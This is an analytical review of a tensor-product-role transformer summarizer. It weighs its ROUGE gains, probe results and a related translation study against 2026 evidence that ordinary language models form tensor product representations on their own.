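Jiang and colleagues examined 100 XSum examples by hand to see whether their model's higher ROUGE scores on that dataset came from guessing facts absent from the source article. The reference summary included such facts in 71 of the examples. The plain transformer matched some of them in 21 cases and the new model in 17. Typical matches were a person's full name, job title or political party, which the models could have learned from other articles during training. The new model was no better at guessing these facts, so its higher scores probably have another cause.

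The check counts only additions that match the reference, so it misses false additions that a model made up, which are much more common. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of the unsupported additions by the summarizers they tested were false. ROUGE is also a poor measure of faithfulness, since its correlation with their annotators' judgments was between 0.16 and 0.20.

Two examples in the appendix to the 2021 paper show the errors that remained. In one article, 60 new patrol boats will guard the Royal Navy's aircraft carriers at Portsmouth. The plain transformer wrote that the carriers would patrol the harbour, and the discrete-role model wrote that there were plans to build carriers in Portsmouth. Both summaries attribute to the carriers a fact about the boats, the kind of mistake that binding fillers to roles should prevent. In the other article, Nottinghamshire's police force decides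 to record harassment of women as a hate crime. The discrete-role model exaggerated this into a "national drive", but the plain transformer did much worse, describing an anti-Semitic conference and women who commit misogyny.

### Roles, size and the translation study

Even if the ROUGE gains are real, they may not come from the roles. The discrete-role model is 6% larger than the plain transformer, and Jiang and colleagues tuned its dictionary size but describe no similar search for the other two models. Size alone doesn't guarantee a gain, since the largest model, with continuous roles, did worst, though a separate problem may have lowered its scores.

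Jiang and colleagues infer from the results of the model with continuous roles that such roles don't suit summarization. The model's ROUGE-1 on Wikihow is almost six points below the plain transformer's, a surprisingly large drop for a model that adds role vectors to the same basic design. If it follows the 2019 design, it doesn't add the unbound filler back. That omission could have caused the drop, and continuous roles might work well if the filler were added back.

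The translation study by Soulos and colleagues makes this more plausible. They compared a plain transformer with a model of almost exactly the same size that has continuous roles and adds the filler back. They trained both to translate English into Turkish and Inuktitut, languages that pack much of their grammar into long words. They scored the output with BLEU, which, like ROUGE, measures overlap with a human reference.

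| Training data | Plain | Continuous roles | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish, 1.4 million sentence pairs | 7.50 | 8.44 | 0.94 |
| Turkish, 5 million | 18.70 | 18.86 | 0.16 |
| Turkish, 36 million | 20.95 | 21.31 | 0.36 |
| Inuktitut, 1.3 million | 14.51 | 15.44 | 0.93 |

The scores for the smallest Turkish set and for Inuktitut are averages of three training runs. On that Turkish set, the gain is about twice the larger of the two models' standard deviations, so random starting weights are unlikely to explain it. The two larger Turkish sets had only one run per model, and their gains are small enough to be due to chance. On the smallest set, splitting Turkish words at their grammatical boundaries before training helped far more than role vectors did. It raised the plain transformer's score from 7.50 to 16.63, and adding role vectors then raised it by only 0.26. On Inuktitut, role vectors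 still added 1.34 after words were split in the same way.

Continuous roles can therefore help a transformer produce language without a role dictionary or a larger model. This result doesn't show that they would also help with summaries, but it leaves the continuous-role summarizer's low scores without a clear explanation. The translation gains were smaller with more data, and none of the four summarization datasets has more than about 310,000 documents. Documents are much longer than subtitle lines, so the counts aren't directly comparable, but Jiang and colleagues did not test whether their gain would hold with more training data.

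Soulos and colleagues also asked people to compare Turkish translations from the models trained on 5 million pairs. With ordinary word splitting, the role-vector model made significantly fewer word-order errors, but the judges found the plain transformer's sentences slightly more fluent. With grammatical splitting, the role-vector model did better on both. A Turkish linguist then compared how well the translations preserved the meaning of the English, using 30 sentences in each of four settings, and the role-vector model was clearly better in only one. Soulos and colleagues concluded that role vectors had improved the model's ability to compose Turkish, but not its ability to determine which Turkish sentence fits the English. The votes on the summaries show a similar pattern, with the role-vector model slightly ahead on grammar and slightly behind on saliency, but these differences could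 easily be due to chance.

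## What the role vectors learned, and whether they had to be built in

The gains on XSum and Wikihow could have several causes. Jiang and colleagues examined which roles the trained model selects and what a classifier can predict from its vectors, to see what the roles contribute.

### Nearly discrete roles

Each role head outputs a weighted average of 50 role embeddings. Jiang and colleagues found that more than 90% of the time, one embedding received over 0.98 of the weight. Because the embeddings have length one, the output is then within 0.04 of that embedding, so the head in practice selects one role. It learned to do this without a training term that rewards selecting a single role.

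According to the authors, attending to a learned dictionary makes the role space more discrete and, as their third premise states, also leads it to encode syntactic structure. The attention weights are evidence only for the discreteness, because a softmax over 50 scores gives one entry a weight of 0.98 whenever its score is about eight higher than each of the others, whatever the entries represent.

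Although the roles are discrete, there are 39 trillion possible role vectors, roughly 400,000 times the number of words in all the XSum articles. In principle, the model could give every word in those articles its own role. Jiang and colleagues don't report how many combinations the model uses or which embeddings it selects for which words, so they describe no counterpart to the determiner role that Palangi and colleagues found. Their evidence that the roles are grammatical comes from probes.

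### Four probes of the decoder

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a frozen model's vectors. If it succeeds, the vectors contain information about that property. Researchers usually probe an encoder's vector for properties of the token at the same position in the input. Jiang and colleagues probed the decoder's vectors for properties of the token it was about to write, using four tasks:

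- Part-of-speech tagging predicts whether the token is, for example, a proper noun or a past-tense verb.
- Dependency labeling predicts the grammatical relation between a token and the word it depends on, such as subject and verb.
- Semantic role labeling starts from a verb and one of its arguments, such as *push* and *Peter*, and predicts whether Peter is the one pushing or the one being pushed.
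- Named entity labeling predicts whether a name belongs to a person, a place, an organization or another category.

Standard language-analysis programs supplied the correct labels. Jiang and colleagues trained the probes on reference summaries from XSum and tested them on summaries that the models wrote. The table gives F1 scores for the sixth and last decoder layer. The plain transformer has no role vectors, so its only score is for the vector that corresponds to the filler.

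| Task | Plain | Roles | Fillers | Bound output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 73.3 | 56.0 | 73.9 | 74.5 |
| Dependency | 86.1 | 60.8 | 86.8 | 86.6 |
| Semantic role | 78.1 | 71.8 | 79.2 | 78.2 |
| Named entity | 73.3 | 42.2 | 76.1 | 73.8 |

The bound output beats the plain transformer on every task here, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. The lead is larger in layer 5, from 1.4 points on part of speech to 3.4 on named entities. But the bound output trails the plain transformer on part of speech in layers 1 and 2, and on dependency in layer 2. These scores are exceptions to Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that binding makes the syntax of the next word easier to read at every layer.

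Another weakness of the comparison is that each model's probe is tested on that model's own summaries. The test is easier if the model writes more regular sentences, so a lead of a point or two could be due to the sentences rather than the vectors.

Only the part-of-speech task is purely about a token that the decoder hasn't yet written. For dependencies and semantic roles, the probe receives vectors from two places in the summary, and the decoder has already received the earlier word as input when it computes the later vector. Likewise, within a name of several words, the decoder has already received the earlier words when it computes the later vectors. The scores on these tasks therefore reflect information about both the coming word and the words already written.

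### Is syntax in the roles and meaning in the fillers?

The best evidence for a division is the contrast between the scores on part of speech and named entities. In layer 6, the last layer, the bound output scores about the same on both, but the roles score 56.0 on part of speech and only 42.2 on named entities. The roles' part-of-speech score is also up from 36.1 in the first layer. The roles evidently carry a lot of information about the grammar of the next word.

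The fillers carry more grammatical information than the roles, scoring 18 points higher on part of speech and 26 points higher on dependency. Jiang and colleagues argue that the roles encode some of the grammar, which leaves less part-of-speech information in the fillers than in the plain transformer's vectors. But the fillers trail the plain model by only about one or two points, and only in layers 1 to 3. From layer 4 on, they equal or beat it. The division is one-sided at best, since the roles may favor syntax but the fillers contain both syntax and meaning.

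Since the layer computes the role from the filler, any syntax in the role must already be in the filler. For the same reason, binding cannot add information to the filler, only rearrange it so that a small classifier can read it more easily. It appears to do so for part of speech, where the bound output scores 0.6 to 1.3 points higher than the filler in every layer. On dependency and semantic roles, binding does not consistently improve the scores.

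On named entities, binding lowers the probe's score in each of the last three layers, by 2.3 points in layer 6. This fits poorly with Jiang and colleagues' explanation of why their model beats the plain transformer on this task. They suggest that syntax in the role complements the content in the filler. For example, whether *Chanel* is a person or a company may depend on whether it is the subject or the object of *wears*. If that explanation is right, adding the role should raise the probe's score. Roles could still have helped indirectly, because each filler includes information from the bound outputs of lower layers.

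Comparing scores across tasks also requires a baseline, such as the score from always guessing the most common label, because the tasks have different labels, some much more predictable than others. Jiang and colleagues don't report one. On semantic roles, for instance, the role vectors score between 71.8 and 73.8 in all six layers. This could mean that the vectors contain a lot of information about who did what, or that always guessing the most common label would already score about 70.

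Jiang and colleagues did not run a second kind of baseline, the control tasks that John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019. In a control task, researchers give each word an arbitrary label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. If the probe succeeds, it can memorize words, so a high score on real grammar is weaker evidence of how the model organizes its vectors. Memorization is a risk here because the decoder's last layer has to identify the next word and many words have one usual part of speech, so a probe could learn which tag goes with each word. The risk also depends on the probe's power, which is unclear because the main text describes a convolution followed by a two-layer network, while the appendix describes a single linear layer.

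Even a simple probe can apparently score almost perfectly without finding a role that applies to any filler. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on three ordinary language models to tell whether a person in a sentence was acting or being acted on. For pairs of people that had appeared in training, such as a doctor and a nurse, accuracy was between 97.5% and 98.9%. For a pair that had not, it fell to about 28%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Dawlah and colleagues attribute this reversal to the probing setup.

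### Do the roles cause the better summaries?

Jiang and colleagues argue that more readable syntax gives the decoder better control over sentence structure and so leads to better summaries. The probes can't establish this, because a model that is better for some other reason, such as its extra parameters, might also have vectors that are easier to read.

Jiang and colleagues make a stronger claim in the conference proceedings abstract than in the preprint's, writing that the probes demonstrate "the performance gain by information specificity of the role vectors". The preprint contains no experiment that changes how specific the roles are and measures the effect on summaries.

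Such an experiment could alter the roles in a trained model. Replacing every role with the average role would show how much the summaries depend on the roles. Changing a role from one typical of subjects to one typical of objects would show whether the decoder uses it as grammatical information. Another experiment could train a version whose role dictionary stays fixed at random values. If that version scored as well, learned syntactic roles could not explain the gain.

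Jiang and colleagues report probe results only for XSum, where their model gained most. If readable syntax caused the gain, the probe advantage should shrink on CNN/Daily Mail, where the ROUGE advantage disappeared. They also report no probe scores for the continuous-role model, so we can't tell whether the dictionary brought syntax into the roles, which is the third premise, or whether freely computed roles would contain just as much.

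### Tensor products in ordinary networks

The second premise is that an ordinary transformer would not have developed such representations on its own. Jiang and colleagues allowed an exception for simple tasks with thorough training data, but argued that language is only partly compositional and has far more complex rules than those tasks.

In August 2026, two of the 2021 authors, Smolensky and Paul Soulos, published much broader evidence with R. Thomas McCoy and Tal Linzen. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* extends a method, now called DISCOVER, that McCoy and colleagues had introduced with recurrent networks. As before, the researchers fit a TPR to a network's internal vectors, replace those vectors with the fitted ones and count how often the output is still correct. They choose the fillers and roles for each input, such as *cats* as subject, *chase* as verb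 and *dogs* as object. Training then sets the filler vectors, the role vectors and one linear transformation of the TPR.

Replacing the vectors is a stricter test than probing them, because DISCOVER has to reproduce everything in the vectors that the output depends on, while a probe can succeed by finding one piece of information. Having many adjustable parameters isn't enough to pass. On small networks that rearranged lists of letters, a scheme with 21 roles, based on distance from both ends of the list, worked better than one with 729 roles based on neighboring letters.

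The researchers then studied seven language models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. They took each model's vector for the period at the end of a sentence and trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from it. For sentences such as *The spy helped the poet*, the decoder was always right, even when the researchers replaced the model's vector with a TPR that used subject, verb and object roles.

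For sentences with more varied grammar, roles based on word order fitted the period vectors much better than roles based on syntax. The TPRs were also easier to decode than the real vectors (in GPT-OSS's middle layer, the decoder reconstructed 96% of sentences from the TPRs and 71% from the real vectors). The researchers infer that the real vectors have the same structure in a noisier form. This experiment doesn't show that the language models use that structure, because the decoder was a new network.

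A second set of experiments used GPT-OSS itself as the decoder. The tasks were arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and rewriting a sentence in the passive, in the present tense or as a question. The researchers replaced GPT-OSS's vectors for the variable part of each input, at every token and in every layer. With roles designed for each task, GPT-OSS's accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of normal, with the largest gap on arithmetic. These roles were more elaborate than "subject" or "object", because each token's vector had to represent that token and all the earlier ones. The role for each represented token depended on its own position and on the position of the token whose vector was being replaced.

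### Editing a role

The researchers can use the same equations to change one part of a structure. Given *The spy helped the clever poet*, they subtract the vector for *clever* as an adjective of the object and add the vector for *clever* as an adjective of the subject. If GPT-OSS relies on this structure, it should respond as though the input were *The clever spy helped the poet*. Across 31 kinds of edit on the six tasks, the output changed as intended 90.3% of the time on average.

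Some edits moved whole phrases. In the present-tense task, moving a relative clause from a singular noun to a plural one also requires a different verb ending, and these edits succeeded 95.8% of the time. When the researchers edited only the vector of the word in question, replacing a filler still worked almost as well, but changing a role worked much less often. Structural information was evidently spread across the vectors of several tokens.

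These edits provide causal evidence, since Smolensky and colleagues can change a role in an ordinary transformer and predict the effect on its output. There is no such evidence for the summarizer, because Jiang and colleagues only read information from the roles they built in.

Another experiment tested whether the models represented roles and fillers separately. A model might instead have unrelated vectors for "*scientist* as subject" and "*scientist* as object". The researchers withheld some role-filler pairs while fitting the TPR, then tested it on inputs that contained them. The TPR did better than chance on inputs with several withheld pairs for all seven language models and for every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic. But the language models may well have met these pairs in training, so the experiment doesn't test how they represent combinations that are new to them. Networks can still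 fail on new combinations, and the researchers suggest that networks may form compositional representations only for combinations they have encountered.

### Other evidence from 2026

Three other papers bear on whether TPRs arise unaided:

- Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, studied a transformer trained only on the moves of 20 million games of Othello. A probe that binds 64 square roles to three fillers (own piece, opponent's piece or empty) recovered the board with 99% accuracy, and edits based on it changed the model's predicted moves almost exactly as the rules require. The evidence for shared structure is milder than the accuracy suggests, because the probe used 52 numbers per square, and with 64 it could have imitated any set of separate linear probes.
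- *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* supports implicit TPRs by using them to reproduce the results of four other methods for interpreting networks, including linear probes. The sentences all follow one template, and the fit is looser for language models, where TPRs explain at least 60% of the variance, than for models designed to represent whole sentences, where they explain at least 90%.
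- The results of Dawlah and colleagues are mixed. Ordinary models clearly encode who did what to whom, but the probes' failure on new pairs gives no support to a role vector that works for every filler, unless the setup is to blame.

### How both views could hold

The 2026 results rule out a broad version of the second premise, that transformers trained on natural text never form TPRs without help, but they don't directly contradict the narrower claim about summarization. Every DISCOVER task has rules that a short program could follow perfectly, and the inputs come from templates. The researchers note that most natural-language tasks are only partly systematic. Othello, with strict rules and millions of games, is even closer to the exception that Jiang and colleagues allowed.

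The method is also limited because the researchers have to supply the roles, which is manageable for a template but much harder for a news article. A good fit shows that the vectors have the structure of a TPR, up to a linear transformation, but the researchers don't claim that the network produces them by multiplying roles by fillers. Several other ways of binding symbols in vectors would fit equally well.

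Scale may explain much of the remaining difference. The plain summarizer had 60 million parameters and learned from one collection of documents, while the seven language models have between about 1.5 billion and 27 billion parameters and learned from far more text. A small model may need built-in roles to acquire structure that a large one can learn from examples. The translation study is weak evidence for this, because role vectors helped most clearly with the smallest Turkish dataset.

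Fitting a TPR to the plain summarizer would test the premise directly. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2019 method called ROLE that learns its own roles, so the test might not require anyone to design roles for news articles. They did not apply ROLE to their plain transformer, and none of the 2026 papers tests a summarizer.
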